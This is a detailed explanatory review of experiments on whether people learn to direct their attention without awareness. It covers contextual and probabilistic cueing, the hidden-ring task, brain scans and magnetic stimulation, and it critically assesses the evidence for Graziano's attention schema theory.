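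The near-zero correlation in 766 people is much harder to dismiss than a null result from 16. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.10. The estimates in the measurement-error study imply reliabilities of roughly 0.45 for the search benefit and 0.27 for a recognition test as long as the one these people took. With those reliabilities, a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.35. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.35 to correct for noise gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.09, and the same correction raises the upper end of the interval to only about 0.29.

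Vadillo and colleagues get a similar answer from a larger body of data. They combined their four experiments with the three by Colagiuri and Livesey, for a total of 1,383 people. The average correlation was 0.04 before correcting for noise and 0.10 afterwards, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.23. As they stress, a true correlation of 0.2 remains possible, but that is far weaker than one would expect if the two scores reflected the same knowledge. Their simulation of a single shared memory predicted an average correlation of 0.30 for one of their experiments, and none of the four produced more than 0.12. The model predicted a considerably lower value for another experiment, so the data don't rule it out in every case.

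Colagiuri and Livesey also compared individual displays. If people learn only a few displays, averaging across all of them could hide a link between recognising a display and finding its target quickly. But the correlation was, if anything, negative in all three experiments (between −0.02 and −0.09), so people tended to benefit slightly more from the displays they failed to recognise. The researchers suggest that recognising a display might interrupt the search, or that people look longer at the displays they have learned less well and so remember them better.

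In *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*, Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023) answer that other factors could weaken the correlation even if there is only one memory. Colagiuri and Livesey averaged the search benefit over the whole session, so a quick learner and a slow one would get different scores even if they ended with the same knowledge. The search benefit may also level off, or even fall, as recognition improves. Both explanations are possible, but they make the single-memory account harder to test, since it would then be consistent with a positive correlation, a negative one or none. *Task-based memory systems in contextual-cueing of visual search and explicit recognition* accordingly describes the question of whether there is one memory or several as still disputed.

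### How much a reaction time reveals

Meyen and colleagues mainly argue that researchers often compare an average over hundreds of trials with a person's ability to get single answers right. Researchers do this when they find a large, highly significant difference in reaction time alongside recognition scores near chance, and infer that the reaction times reflect more knowledge than the recognition scores do. This argument does not depend on correlations.

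Newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than newborn girls on average, and anyone who weighs enough babies will find the difference. But individual weights have a standard deviation of about 400 grams. Someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight can therefore achieve a d' of only 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25, and will be right about 55% of the time. The guesser and the person who calculates the averages have the same information, so the poor guesses are not a sign of hidden knowledge.

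The same conversion works for reaction times:

*d'* = *average difference in reaction time* ÷ *standard deviation from trial to trial*

In the ring task, uninformed participants responded about ten milliseconds faster on the likely side. If the standard deviation of reaction times across trials is 100 milliseconds, d' is 0.1. Suppose the line appeared equally often on both sides, and someone had to guess from the reaction time alone whether it had been on the likely side. Their best strategy would be to guess "likely" whenever the response was faster than the midpoint between the two averages. That midpoint is 0.05 standard deviations from each average, so they would be right about 52% of the time.

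The assumed 100 milliseconds is plausible. With 140 trials on the likely side and 30 on the unlikely side, it implies a standard error of about 4.0 milliseconds for a group of 25, close to the 4.33 that Wilterson and colleagues reported. An explicit test scored trial by trial would need nearly 4,000 answers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 52% accuracy from guessing. A near-chance result on a test of ordinary length therefore does not necessarily indicate less knowledge than the reaction times do.

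Meyen and colleagues applied this reasoning to 20 contextual cueing studies with 56 experiments or conditions. When they had data from every trial, they labelled the faster half of each participant's responses "old" and the slower half "new", then calculated d' as they would for a recognition test. When they had only published statistics, they estimated d' from the statistical test result and the number of trials, using a generous assumption about how much the benefit varies between people. They then subtracted the recognition test's d' from the reaction-time d'. A positive difference would mean that reaction times separate old displays from new ones better than participants' answers do.

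By the end of Chun and Jiang's original study, the 14 participants were 50 milliseconds faster with repeated displays than with new ones. Reaction times in a long search vary by around 200 milliseconds, so this corresponds to a d' of 0.24. In the recognition test, participants said yes to 39.3% of old displays and 35.1% of new ones, a d' of 0.11. The d' was therefore 0.13 higher for reaction times than for recognition, but the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −0.29 to 0.55.

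Nineteen of the 20 studies gave no significant evidence that reaction times were more sensitive in any condition. The exception, a study by Conci and von Mühlenen, gave such evidence in four conditions. But in all four, people were already 151 to 211 milliseconds faster with the "repeated" displays in the first block, before any display had been repeated, so those displays may just have been easier to search.

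The reanalysis shows that the usual evidence does not support implicit learning, but it is less successful at showing that reaction times and answers are equally sensitive. Many of the studies are small, and the interval for Chun and Jiang's experiment is compatible with a substantial advantage for reaction times. By Bayes factors, 28 of the 56 conditions favoured no advantage, 24 were inconclusive, and four (all from the exceptional study) favoured one. The difference favoured reaction times in 37 of the 56 conditions, but this doesn't support implicit learning, because Meyen and colleagues deliberately made choices that would favour finding an advantage. They declined to average the studies for the same reason, and because the studies differ so much. Their case therefore rests largely on individual null results, the same weakness that the earlier pooling exposed in other researchers' arguments.

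Colagiuri and Livesey also analysed individuals in their largest experiment. Of the 766 people, 48 had reaction times that were significantly more sensitive than their answers, which is 6.3%, barely above the 5% expected by chance. But each person's scores are so noisy that the test would have missed most real but modest advantages for reaction times.

### Knowing that a display is familiar

Even if participants recognise repeated displays slightly better than chance, that would not show that they use this knowledge to search. In a 2019 review of the field, Sisk and colleagues consider the learning mostly implicit and largely independent of awareness. They point out that an implicit memory could make a repeated display feel more familiar. Awareness would then be a by-product of the learning, and removing it would leave the search benefit intact.

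The recognition test also doesn't quite measure what participants learned. They find the T faster because they have learned where it is, and someone can know a display is old without knowing where its target was. The target-guessing test comes closer. According to Meyen and colleagues, recent studies with more refined tests of this kind usually find performance above chance and sizeable correlations with the search benefit. These results are better evidence than recognition scores that correct guesses and faster search have a common source. But a learned habit can also produce the right answer, which is the usual weakness of generation tasks.

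If patients with amnesia found targets faster in displays they couldn't consciously remember, the benefit would be unlikely to depend on conscious memory. But Chun and Phelps reported in 1999 that patients with amnesia and hippocampal damage had a deficit in this kind of contextual learning. They took this to mean that the hippocampus helps people learn relations between things even when they are unaware of them. A critic could answer that the simplest explanation for losing both conscious memory and the search benefit is that both need the same memory. Manns and Squire found in 2001 that patients whose damage was largely confined to the hippocampus did show the benefit, while those with more extensive damage to the medial temporal lobe did not. Such studies rely on small groups of patients, and Meyen and colleagues, who included both studies in their reanalysis, found no reliable advantage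 for reaction times in either.

So the defenders have good reasons to doubt that conscious recognition drives the search, but most published tests don't show that participants were unaware. The evidence that learning does not depend on awareness is better than the evidence for the separate claim that people learn without awareness.

### From repeated displays to a single rule

Probabilistic cueing comes closer to the ring task. Participants search for the same T, but no display repeats. The target appears more often in one quarter of the screen than in the others, so there is only one spatial rule to learn. *Unconscious or underpowered?*, the follow-up to the contextual cueing analysis, pools earlier experiments and finds signs of awareness that the individual experiments were too small to detect. Two new studies with more sensitive tests also found awareness. The researchers conclude that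 the measures are too unreliable for a correlation between learning and awareness to reach significance, even if people's knowledge were completely explicit.

*Is probabilistic cuing of visual search an inflexible attentional habit?* draws on pooled data and large experiments to report that participants notice the favoured quarter, notice when the target no longer appears there more often, and can still say afterwards which quarter it was. Small experiments can suggest otherwise. In *Location probability learning in 3-dimensional virtual search environments*, seven of 16 people chose the correct quarter, compared with the four expected from guessing. The difference is not significant, since guessing would produce seven or more correct answers about 8% of the time. But seven is also the score expected if a quarter of the participants knew the answer and the rest guessed. The researchers advise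 caution in interpreting a single question put to so few people.

Some results do not indicate awareness. In the search task with 38 participants described earlier, 28 failed to identify the favoured quarter in a four-way choice, almost exactly the number expected from guessing. That many failures would have been unlikely if a fifth of the participants had known the answer.

The ring rule should be harder to notice than a favoured part of the screen, because the line appears all over the grid. The high rates of awareness found in probabilistic cueing therefore may not apply to it. Participants may well be unaware of the ring rule more often, but the experiments still need to demonstrate this.

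Other criticisms apply less well here. When there is only one rule to learn, a test can't miss knowledge of just a few displays out of 12, so a direct question is more likely to detect whatever the participant knows. The problem returns if people learn a separate pairing for each ring position, as they might. Regression to the mean matters when researchers exclude many people for showing awareness. Wilterson and colleagues excluded nobody for that reason in the original uninformed group, and only one person in the scanner study. Alamia and colleagues left out five of 23 when they analysed the participants who had not described the colour rule, so regression to the mean could have affected their result somewhat more.

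The warning about correlations applies here. If reaction times vary by 100 milliseconds from trial to trial, noise alone would give individual ring scores a standard deviation of about 20 milliseconds, and the observed figure was about 22. Hardly any of the variation in scores would then reflect real differences between people, so the lack of a correlation between these scores and awareness would be almost no evidence that the two are unrelated.

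The comparison of sensitivities needs adjusting when the question is about a single rule. A participant who has to recognise a display gets one look at it, but a participant who has to name the likely side can draw on the whole session. Suppose participants could compare their own average reaction times on the two sides after 200 trials. The true difference might be ten milliseconds, but with an error of about 20 milliseconds from noise, the faster side would be the likely one only about 69% of the time. For a single forced choice between left and right, 69% is therefore a fairer benchmark than 52%. If a group chose correctly 69% of the time, its answers would be as informative as its reaction times, and there would be no need to suppose that the reaction times contained more information.

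Nobody gave participants in the ring task that forced choice, so the existing data don't allow the comparison. If the benchmark were exactly 69%, about 40 people who were truly guessing would usually be enough to show that their answers fell short of it. But given the uncertainty in the measured ring effect, the benchmark could be anywhere from about 54% to 81%. An experimenter would need a considerably larger group, and both measures from each person, to show that people's attention follows the rule better than their answers do.

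## Experiments that hide the cue, and brain scans

In most of the experiments described so far, participants could see the cue, and the dispute was over whether they knew what it predicted. Experimenters can also hide the cue. If people who can't report the rule learn it only when they can see the cue, then seeing the cue helps them learn in some way other than by letting them work the rule out.

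### A black ring among black rings

Wilterson and colleagues hid the cue in the ring task just by changing its colour from red to black. The cue flashes for 35 milliseconds before a grid of black rings replaces it. People can notice a red cue because nothing else on the screen is red. A black cue has the same size, shape and colour as the grid's rings, one of which appears in exactly the same place, so people see the whole grid appear at once.

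This is *backward masking*, so called because the mask comes after the stimulus it hides. Gayet, Van der Stigchel and Paffen (2013), in *Seeing is believing*, point out that backward masking disrupts feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones. A masked stimulus might therefore still affect simple processes that need only the first forward pass of signals through the visual system. Masks also work less well where people are attending. Boyer and Ro (2007) found this with a related kind of mask in *Attention attenuates metacontrast masking*. Their finding supports the decision not to mention the black ring until after the last trial.

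Experiment 3 was otherwise the same as experiment 2. Afterwards the experimenters asked participants whether they had noticed a black ring before the grid, and showed them a slowed-down trial in which the ring was obvious. One person had seen it during the task, and three more thought they might have seen it on fewer than five trials. Wilterson and colleagues removed all four, along with two people who got too many tilts wrong and two whose eyesight could not be corrected, leaving 27 participants.

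These 27 people still responded faster when the line appeared at the ring's position, so the ring drew their attention even though they did not report seeing it. This exogenous effect was 7.43 milliseconds (standard error 2.90, p = 0.016). The endogenous effect of 3.78 milliseconds (standard error 2.88) did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.20).

People's attention didn't follow the rule when they couldn't see the ring. The people in experiment 2 could see it, and their attention followed the rule even though they apparently didn't know what it was. Wilterson and colleagues conclude that seeing the ring must help in some way other than letting people work out a strategy. Attention schema theory, which holds that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of attention, predicts this result.

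The endogenous effect might also have been too small to detect, or too slow to develop. The researchers therefore had 36 people do 600 trials with the black ring in experiment 4, which took about 40 minutes. They again excluded four others who might have seen the ring. There was no clear effect in the first 500 trials, but in the last 100 the endogenous effect was 10.70 milliseconds (standard error 3.62, p = 0.006), as large as with a red ring. The researchers had planned to test only this last block, and the result would still have been significant after correcting for tests of all six blocks.

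Wilterson and colleagues speculate that people may have two ways of learning the rule, a fast one that depends on seeing the cue and a slower one that doesn't. The idea rests on only one block, with about 15 trials per person on the unlikely side. Some participants might also have begun to glimpse the cue late in the session without mentioning it. If the late effect is real, hiding the cue delays learning but doesn't prevent it.

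The first 500 trials contain more information than the researchers report. If the other blocks were about as noisy as the last one, and their noise was independent, the average over the first five blocks would have a standard error of about 1.6 milliseconds. That would be precise enough to distinguish no learning from an effect of four or five milliseconds that was present from early on.

### Testing the gap between the groups

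| Ring | People | Trials | Likely side | Endogenous effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, experiment 2 | 25 | 200 | 70% | 10.43 ms (4.33) |
| Black, experiment 3 | 27 | 200 | 70% | 3.78 ms (2.88) |
| Black, experiment 4 | 36 | Last 100 of 600 | 70% | 10.70 ms (3.62) |
| Red, in the scanner | 18 | 600 | 85% | 12.66 ms (2.70) |
| Black, in the scanner | 17 | 600 | 85% | 0.86 ms (2.81) |

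A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the groups differ. The gap between the effects in experiments 2 and 3 is 6.65 milliseconds, with a standard error of √(4.33² + 2.88²), or about 5.2. If hiding the ring made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in five. Wilterson and colleagues don't report a test of this gap in their 2020 paper.

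The exogenous effect shrank by almost as much, from 13.83 milliseconds in experiment 2 to 7.43 in experiment 3. These two experiments alone are not good evidence that hiding the ring harms endogenous attention but spares exogenous attention. The drop in the exogenous effect may well be noise, because the informed participants in experiment 1 had an exogenous effect of only 7.29 milliseconds with a red ring. But the drop in the endogenous effect could also be noise.

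In the scanner study, Wilterson and colleagues compared the red and black rings in separate groups, with a stronger rule and three times as many trials as in experiments 2 and 3. The endogenous effect was 11.79 milliseconds larger with the red ring (standard error 3.89, p = 0.005). Averaging this difference with the earlier one, weighted by precision, gives about 10 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 3. This is fairly good evidence that people learn the rule less well, or at least more slowly, when they can't see the ring. It doesn't contradict the late learning in experiment 4, because a group that learned nothing for 500 trials and then had an effect of 10.7 milliseconds would average only 1.8 over the whole session, well within the margin of error around 0.86.

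It is harder to say that awareness made the difference. A red ring also stands out more from the grid, so it gives the brain a clearer signal about where the cue was. In the scanner study, the experimenters pointed out the red ring before the task but didn't mention the black one. People might learn faster from a conspicuous stimulus than from a faint one even if consciousness plays no part.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using a barely visible ring and comparing people who see it with people who don't. The ring would be physically the same for everyone. But the experimenters would have to find out who saw it, and asking during the task would direct attention to the ring.

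### Arrows that stop being reliable

Travers, Frith and Shea (2017), in *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness*, compared seen and unseen cues in the same people. On each trial, a double arrow pointed left or right, then a mask made of both arrows covered it, and then an X appeared on one side of the screen. Participants pressed the key for that side. The arrow lasted 400 milliseconds when it was meant to be visible and 33 milliseconds when it was meant to be hidden. It pointed to the correct side on 75% of the trials in one 100-trial block and on 25% in another. Nobody told participants when the blocks changed.

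People already tend to follow arrows, and Travers and colleagues tested whether they would adjust this habit to how often the arrows were right. The 26 people analysed did so when they could see the arrows. They responded faster on the side the arrow pointed to when it was usually right, and showed no reliable difference when it was usually wrong. Hidden arrows sped up responses on the side they pointed to by about 9 milliseconds, but this effect did not change with how often the arrows were right. The difference between visible and hidden arrows was significant when tested directly (p = 0.002). When people were later asked which way the hidden arrows pointed, exactly 50% of their answers were right.

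A second experiment measured how quickly people moved their eyes to the target. The arrows were right 50%, 69% or 88% of the time, in blocks of 33 to 38 trials. The 14 people who saw the arrows relied on them more when the arrows were right more often, but the 14 whose arrows were hidden did not. The difference between the groups was again significant (p = 0.009).

The arrows were only partly hidden this time, since people could tell which way they pointed on 65% of trials. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* argues that people can make such judgements correctly through unconscious processing, so the 65% doesn't prove that they saw the arrows. Travers and colleagues also point out that a few glimpses should have made learning easier. Partial visibility therefore can't explain why these people failed to adapt.

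Timing might explain it, though. In the first experiment, the target appeared 433 milliseconds after the onset of a visible arrow but only 66 milliseconds after the onset of a hidden one. People who had learned how far to trust a hidden arrow would have had very little time to use that knowledge. The ring experiments don't have this problem, because the line appears half a second after the ring whether the ring is red or black.

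Travers and colleagues claim only that *rapid* learning requires awareness. They accept that people might learn from hidden arrows if they had more than 100 trials before the rule changed. That fits experiment 4, in which the effect took 500 trials to appear.

### Dots that pull attention the wrong way

*Extracting probability in the absence of visual awareness* (Hung, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a different kind of hidden cue and seems to contradict these results. A faint dot flashed on the left or right for 50 milliseconds, with a jumble of letters shown before and after to hide it. The target, a tilted patch of stripes, then appeared on one side. Participants reported its tilt and guessed which side the dot had been on. Each experiment had two phases, and the dot's relation to the target changed between them.

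| Experiment | People | Target on dot's side, first phase | Target on dot's side, second phase | Second-phase responses on the dot's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 75% | 18 ms faster |
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 75% | 17 ms slower |
| 3 | 20 | 50% | 25% | 7 ms faster |
| 4 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 16 ms slower |

In the first experiment, people responded faster where the target was more likely to appear, as if they had learned the rule. The Psychonomic Society's *Connecting the dots when we can't see them*, a summary for general readers, describes only this experiment. But the first and third experiments are the weakest evidence of the four, because a flash attracts attention to its own location even if people haven't learned a rule. In a pilot experiment by Hung and colleagues, the dot never predicted anything, and people were still about 16 milliseconds faster on its side.

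The second and fourth experiments are more surprising because, after a phase in which the dot was useless, people responded more slowly on the side where the target had become more likely. Neither the automatic pull of the dot nor a tendency to use the rule can explain this, since both should have made people faster. The fourth experiment was a planned replication of the second with twice as many people, so the reversal is unlikely to be a fluke.

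The comparison between the third and fourth experiments is the best evidence that people registered how often the dot and target went together. In both, the dot was useless at first and then became informative, but in opposite directions. The two results differ by about 23 milliseconds, and the published statistics imply a standard error of about 6 milliseconds.

Hung and colleagues suggest that rare events attract attention when people process the cue unconsciously. They proposed this after seeing the reversal, and it makes the learning odd, because the learning directs attention to the less likely place. They also tested whether visible dots would have the same effect. Five people who saw the dots clearly responded 140 milliseconds faster on the dot's side. The group was tiny, but the effect was so large and so different that occasional glimpses of the dot are unlikely to explain the reversal.

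Hung and colleagues therefore provide some evidence that people can pick up a statistical relation from cues they don't see, but they don't show that people can use it to their advantage. The learning may also have been slow. In the fourth experiment, the reversal appeared only in the last two blocks, after 480 trials, although in the second experiment it appeared in a session of 320 trials.

Other studies suggest that people learn more readily from visible cues and can then apply what they learned to hidden ones. Gayet and colleagues mixed visible arrows with arrows that they hid by showing a strong pattern to the other eye. Although the hidden arrows never predicted anything, they sped up responses on the side they pointed to when the visible arrows were right 80% of the time, but not when the visible arrows were right only half the time. In a second experiment, people used the visible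 arrows in the same way whether the hidden arrows were right 50% or 100% of the time.

*Prior Expectation Modulates Repetition Suppression without Perceptual Awareness* reports something similar for pairs of striped patterns where the first pattern could be hidden. When visible and hidden first patterns were mixed, the context changed how people responded to a repetition. When every first pattern was hidden, 20 people still responded faster to repetitions, but the context made no difference.

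This suggests a further test of the ring task, in which experimenters train people with a red ring and then switch to a black one. If attention still shifted to the likely side, people would need to see the ring to learn the rule quickly, but not to apply it. If the shift disappeared at once, they would need to see the ring each time to apply the rule. The published experiments hid the ring throughout, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

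### What the scanner recorded

Reaction times show that attention followed the rule, but reveal little about the brain activity involved. In the scanner study, Wilterson and colleagues used functional MRI, which detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, to compare the brain's response to the line on unlikely-side and likely-side trials. If the brain has learned to expect the line on the right of the ring, a line on the left violates that expectation, and any area that helps to correct it should become more active.

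They had predicted this would happen in the right *temporoparietal junction*, a region towards the back of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Damage there can cause severe spatial neglect, and people also use the region when they think about what others are attending to.

With the red ring, the right temporoparietal junction was indeed more active on unlikely-side trials, as were five other areas, including the precuneus and the middle cingulate on both sides of the brain. With the black ring, nothing in the right hemisphere reached significance. The researchers then looked only at the right temporoparietal junction, which makes a weak response easier to detect, and still found no significant response. In a direct comparison of the two groups, the response in that region was significantly greater with the red ring.

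Each type of trial uses the same kinds of ring, grid and line, so any difference in brain response must come from where the line appeared relative to the ring. The scans therefore show that this relation affected the brains of 18 people who said they had not noticed it. They don't show that these people were unaware of the rule, because someone with a hunch that the line would appear on the right might be faintly surprised to see it on the left, and that surprise could produce the same response.

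Like the reaction times, the response might come from a comparison with the last trial rather than from a lasting rule. With an 85% rule, the line has switched sides since the previous trial on 85% of unlikely-side trials but only 15% of likely-side ones. The researchers could check this by comparing unlikely-side trials that followed a likely-side trial with those that followed another unlikely-side trial, although there would be few of the second kind.

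The method for finding active areas was also fairly lenient. The researchers first kept every point on the brain's surface where the difference passed an uncorrected threshold of p = 0.05, which one point in twenty would pass by chance. They then discarded clusters below a minimum size, which was 337 square millimetres in the right hemisphere. The cluster in the temporoparietal junction covered 403. This method is standard, but such a low first threshold tends to produce large clusters with vague boundaries, and the method relies heavily on the simulation used to set the minimum size. The result is more credible than a cluster of that size elsewhere would be, because the researchers had predicted the region beforehand.

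The black ring also produced two clusters, one in the left angular gyrus and one in the left medial prefrontal cortex. They were larger than the cluster in the right temporoparietal junction, and nobody had predicted them. If they are real, the brain registered the relation between the hidden ring and the line even though the reaction times did not reflect it.

Much of the researchers' interpretation depends on these two clusters. The right temporoparietal junction responds to rare and unexpected events, which could explain its activity without reference to the control of attention. Wilterson and colleagues answer that unlikely-side trials were just as rare with the black ring. But a line on the left is rare only in relation to the ring. If the brain had hardly registered where the black ring was, it could not have treated one side as rarer than the other. The researchers use the left-hemisphere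 clusters to argue that it had registered this, but that result was surprising and came from 17 people, with a lenient threshold.

Another established idea is that the region helps redirect attention to something important in an unexpected place, as when the line appears on the wrong side. Wilterson and colleagues object that the ring also draws attention when it appears, yet they found no significant response to it in the region. They think the region becomes active when a prediction about attention turns out to be wrong and the brain has to correct its model of attention. That would explain why the region responded only in the group whose attention had come to follow the ring.

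They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. The same region is active when people recall events from their own lives or think about other minds, so activity there doesn't show which process is occurring. A scan also can't show that a shift of attention depends on this activity, only that the two occur together.

### Disrupting the region with magnetic pulses

In *Contextual Updating in Attentional Orienting Relies on the Right Temporoparietal Junction*, Parisi, Mazzi and colleagues (2026) tested what a brain region contributes with magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head briefly disrupts activity in the brain beneath it. An arrow indicated where a striped patch would appear and was right on 75% of trials. Participants could see the arrow and knew that it was helpful, but not how often it was right. On every trial, the coil delivered three pulses between 250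 and 350 milliseconds after the patch appeared. In the comparison condition, a sham coil made the same noise without stimulating the brain.

The researchers wanted to separate two processes. One is redirecting attention when the arrow is wrong, which slows responses on those trials. The other is *contextual updating*, or revising one's expectations based on what just happened. The sign of updating is the sequence effect mentioned earlier, in which a misleading cue slows responses more when it follows a correct one.

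With the sham coil, people took 514 milliseconds to respond after a wrong arrow if the previous arrow had been correct, and 499 if it had been wrong. The pulses reduced this 15-millisecond difference to 5. After a correct arrow, people responded faster if the previous arrow had also been correct, by 9 milliseconds with the sham coil and 7 with the pulses. With the pulses, people still responded more slowly overall when the arrow was wrong. Parisi and colleagues conclude that the right temporoparietal junction helps to update expectations, and that their results do not support the idea that it redirects attention.

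This means the extra activity in the scans might instead come from the brain revising how much it relies on the ring after the target appears on the unlikely side. To do that, the brain would have to track the relation between two things on the screen, but not represent its own attention. This explanation is also consistent with the possibility that the activity could reflect a comparison with the last trial.

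The evidence for this reading also has weaknesses. The published averages imply that the delay caused by a wrong arrow fell from about 29 milliseconds to about 21 under stimulation, and the analysis found a significant interaction (p = 0.037). The pulses may therefore have also affected how attention was redirected. They came late, too, and Parisi and colleagues accept that the region could have helped to redirect attention before the pulses began.

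How the researchers selected participants is a bigger problem. They excluded six of the 24 because they did not show the expected effect of the previous trial with the sham coil, and a seventh for technical reasons. The remaining 17 were therefore selected partly for having a large effect under sham, but not for the size of their effect under stimulation. Regression to the mean would make the effect look smaller under stimulation even if the pulses did nothing.

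In one account the brain is correcting a model of attention, and in the other it is correcting its expectations about the task in general. An experiment with a rule unrelated to location could help to separate them. For example, the colour of the ring could predict the tilt of a line that always appeared in the same place. If the right temporoparietal junction responded to unexpected tilts, that would favour general updating, because attention would already be in the right place. Wilterson and colleagues could reply that an unexpected tilt attracts extra attention even when the location doesn't change, so the experimenters would also have to measure whether it did.

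## Theory and simulation: whether a self-model explains the change

The idea that the brain models its own attention comes from the *attention schema theory*, which the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano, a co-author of the ring experiments, has developed with colleagues since 2011. The theory claims that the brain uses this model to control its attention, and that people believe they have conscious experience because of the information in the model. The ring experiments mainly test the claim about control.

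### Controlling attention like an arm

*The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) begins with an idea from control engineering. Someone learning to reach for objects could try out muscle forces and repeat whichever ones worked, or they could build a simple model of how muscle forces move the arm and use it to plan new reaches. Research on movement suggests that the brain relies heavily on such a model, the *body schema*. Women who wore feathered hats, for example, came to avoid knocking the feathers, as if the hat had become part of their body schema. Errors in the schema lead to errors in movement, so the hand misses if the schema has the arm in the wrong place. If the arm is numb and out of sight, a person may struggle even to hold it still.

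The brain also has to aim attention, hold it steady and pull it away from distractions, and on Graziano's theory it does this with an *attention schema*, a model of attention. In Wilterson and colleagues' version of the analogy, endogenous attention is like moving your own arm, and exogenous attention is like having something push it. A push moves the arm whether or not the brain has a model of the arm, so only endogenous control depends on the schema. The schema should still track both kinds of movement, because the brain can't plan the next shift of attention without knowing where attention is now.

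The schema has a descriptive part, which represents the current state of attention, and a predictive part, which represents how attention should be adjusted. In the ring task, the descriptive part would represent attention as being on the ring, and the predictive part would hold the adjustment "one place to the right". Neither would represent neurons or competing signals, since the brain does not need those details to direct attention.

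### What the theory predicts for the ring task

According to the theory, a person is conscious of something when they are attending to it and their schema represents that attention. If the ring draws someone's attention but they don't see it, their schema must not have represented that shift of attention. Wilterson and colleagues derive three predictions from this.

The ring should draw exogenous attention whether or not people see it or know the rule, because a push needs no model.

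The endogenous shift should require people to see the ring. To move attention one place to the right of the ring, the brain has to know that attention is on the ring. If the descriptive part of the schema does not include this, the predictive part may contain the correct adjustment but have nothing to apply it to.

The endogenous shift should not require people to know the rule. To be conscious of the rule, a person would have to attend to the idea of it, and the schema would have to represent that attention. But the task requires people to move their attention around a screen, not towards or away from an idea.

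The results mostly agreed with these predictions, apart from the late learning with the black ring. The black ring still drew attention. If it hadn't, people might have failed to see it because they weren't attending to it, and that failure would not have been evidence of a gap in the schema.

A 1997 experiment by McCormick, reviewed in Thorat and Chopra's *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026), fits the same pattern. Participants knew that the target usually appeared opposite the cue. They identified targets faster on the opposite side when they reported seeing the cue, but faster at the cue's own location when they didn't. So knowing the rule didn't help them when they hadn't seen the cue. Thorat and Chopra treat this only as supporting evidence, because the brain may have received a weaker signal on the trials where participants missed the cue.

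In the arm analogy, the force on the arm corresponds to the rule, and people can adapt to either without being aware of it. The ring's pull on attention corresponds to the arm's position. People need to see the ring because the controller needs information about that position.

The late learning is harder for the theory to explain. Wilterson and colleagues speculate that the slower way of learning doesn't use a model. This is reasonable, but it weakens the prediction about the hidden ring. If people can learn the shift without a schema given enough trials, the theory predicts only that they will learn it faster when they see the ring, and many other theories predict that too.

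### A self-model that its owner cannot describe

Wilterson and colleagues write that the attention schema contains "descriptive and predictive information about attention, none of which enters consciousness", and they call it a common misunderstanding to think that people are conscious of what is in the schema. They compare it to the brain's processing of colour, which adds information that lets a person say an apple is red but doesn't tell them how the brain worked out the colour. Similarly, the schema adds information that lets a person say "I am aware of the ring", but the person can't inspect the schema itself.

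An attention schema would be a self-model, so on this theory a self-model can change what people do even if they can't say what changed. But a participant who had learned only a habit, or had unconsciously learned a fact about the display, would also be unable to report the change.

### A habit, a fact about the display, or a model of attention

| | Habit | Model of the world | Model of one's own attention |
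|---|---|---|---|
| What people learn | When the ring is here, attend there | Lines tend to appear to the right of rings | When attention is drawn somewhere, extend it to the right |
| Ring at a new position | No shift, except perhaps near trained positions | Shift | Shift |
| Ring that people don't see | Shift may develop slowly | Shift, if the brain registers the ring well enough | Little or no shift |
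| Another stimulus pulls attention off the ring | Shift starts from the ring | Shift starts from the ring | Shift starts from wherever attention is |

The habit in the table is a habit of attention, not of pressing a particular key.

A brain could also use both kinds of model at once. To direct attention well, it needs to know where the line is likely to appear, which a model of the world could predict, and where attention is now, which an attention schema could track. Graziano could then be right that people control their attention with a self-model, even if they learned only a fact about lines and rings in the ring task and their self-model did not change.

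### Rings in new positions

In their sixth experiment, Wilterson and colleagues tested whether people could apply what they had learned at positions where they had never seen the ring. Researchers had asked the same question about the arm. If people adapt to a force while reaching in a few directions, but the adjustment doesn't carry over to the directions in between, they may have learned only a set of separate corrections. The idea of an adaptable model of the arm became widely accepted only after experiments showed that the adjustment does carry over, at least to nearby directions.

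The analysis included 44 people. For each of them, the experimenters chose 16 of the 22 ring positions at random and used only those for the first 384 trials. The line appeared on the likely side of the ring 85% of the time. The experimenters did not tell participants the rule. The endogenous effect in this phase was 10.47 milliseconds (standard error 2.00).

Then, without announcement, the ring began to appear at all 22 positions. The 85% rule still held at the 16 trained positions. At the six new ones, which accounted for 40% of the trials, the line was equally likely to appear on either side. This phase had 308 trials, in four blocks of 77.

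| Block | Endogenous effect at the six new positions (standard error) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.70 ms (5.45) |
| 2 | 2.81 ms (4.55) |
| 3 | 2.25 ms (4.88) |
| 4 | 3.04 ms (4.51) |

The effect was significant in the first block (p = 0.017) but not in the later ones. Wilterson and colleagues had predicted this pattern, expecting people to apply the old rule at the new positions at first and then learn that it didn't hold there.

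A preference for places where lines had often appeared is unlikely to explain the first block. Suppose the likely side is the right, and take a new ring position near the middle of the grid. Few lines had appeared to its right during training, because no ring had appeared at the new position. Many had appeared to its left, because that place was on the likely side of the ring two places further left. For most new positions, this preference would therefore have made people faster on the unlikely side.

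A single general rule does not easily explain why the effect faded only at the new positions. Across the whole second phase, the line still appeared on the likely side in about 71% of trials (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.5), so anyone who had learned such a rule, whether about lines or about their own attention, had little reason to drop it. To lose the effect only at the new positions, people had to learn that those six were exceptions, and each had come up only about five times in the first block. If people did learn this so quickly, at least some of their learning was tied to particular positions, as the habit account proposes. The effect at the new positions in the first block might then have spread from neighbouring trained positions.

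The fading may also be partly noise. The effect in the first block was 11 milliseconds larger than the average of the other three, but if the errors in the blocks are independent, this difference has a standard error of about 6 milliseconds. A constant effect of about 5 milliseconds would fit all four blocks acceptably, and it would better support a general rule because people would have kept applying the rule throughout. Wilterson and colleagues report this phase only for the new positions, so it is unclear whether the effect persisted at the 16 trained ones.

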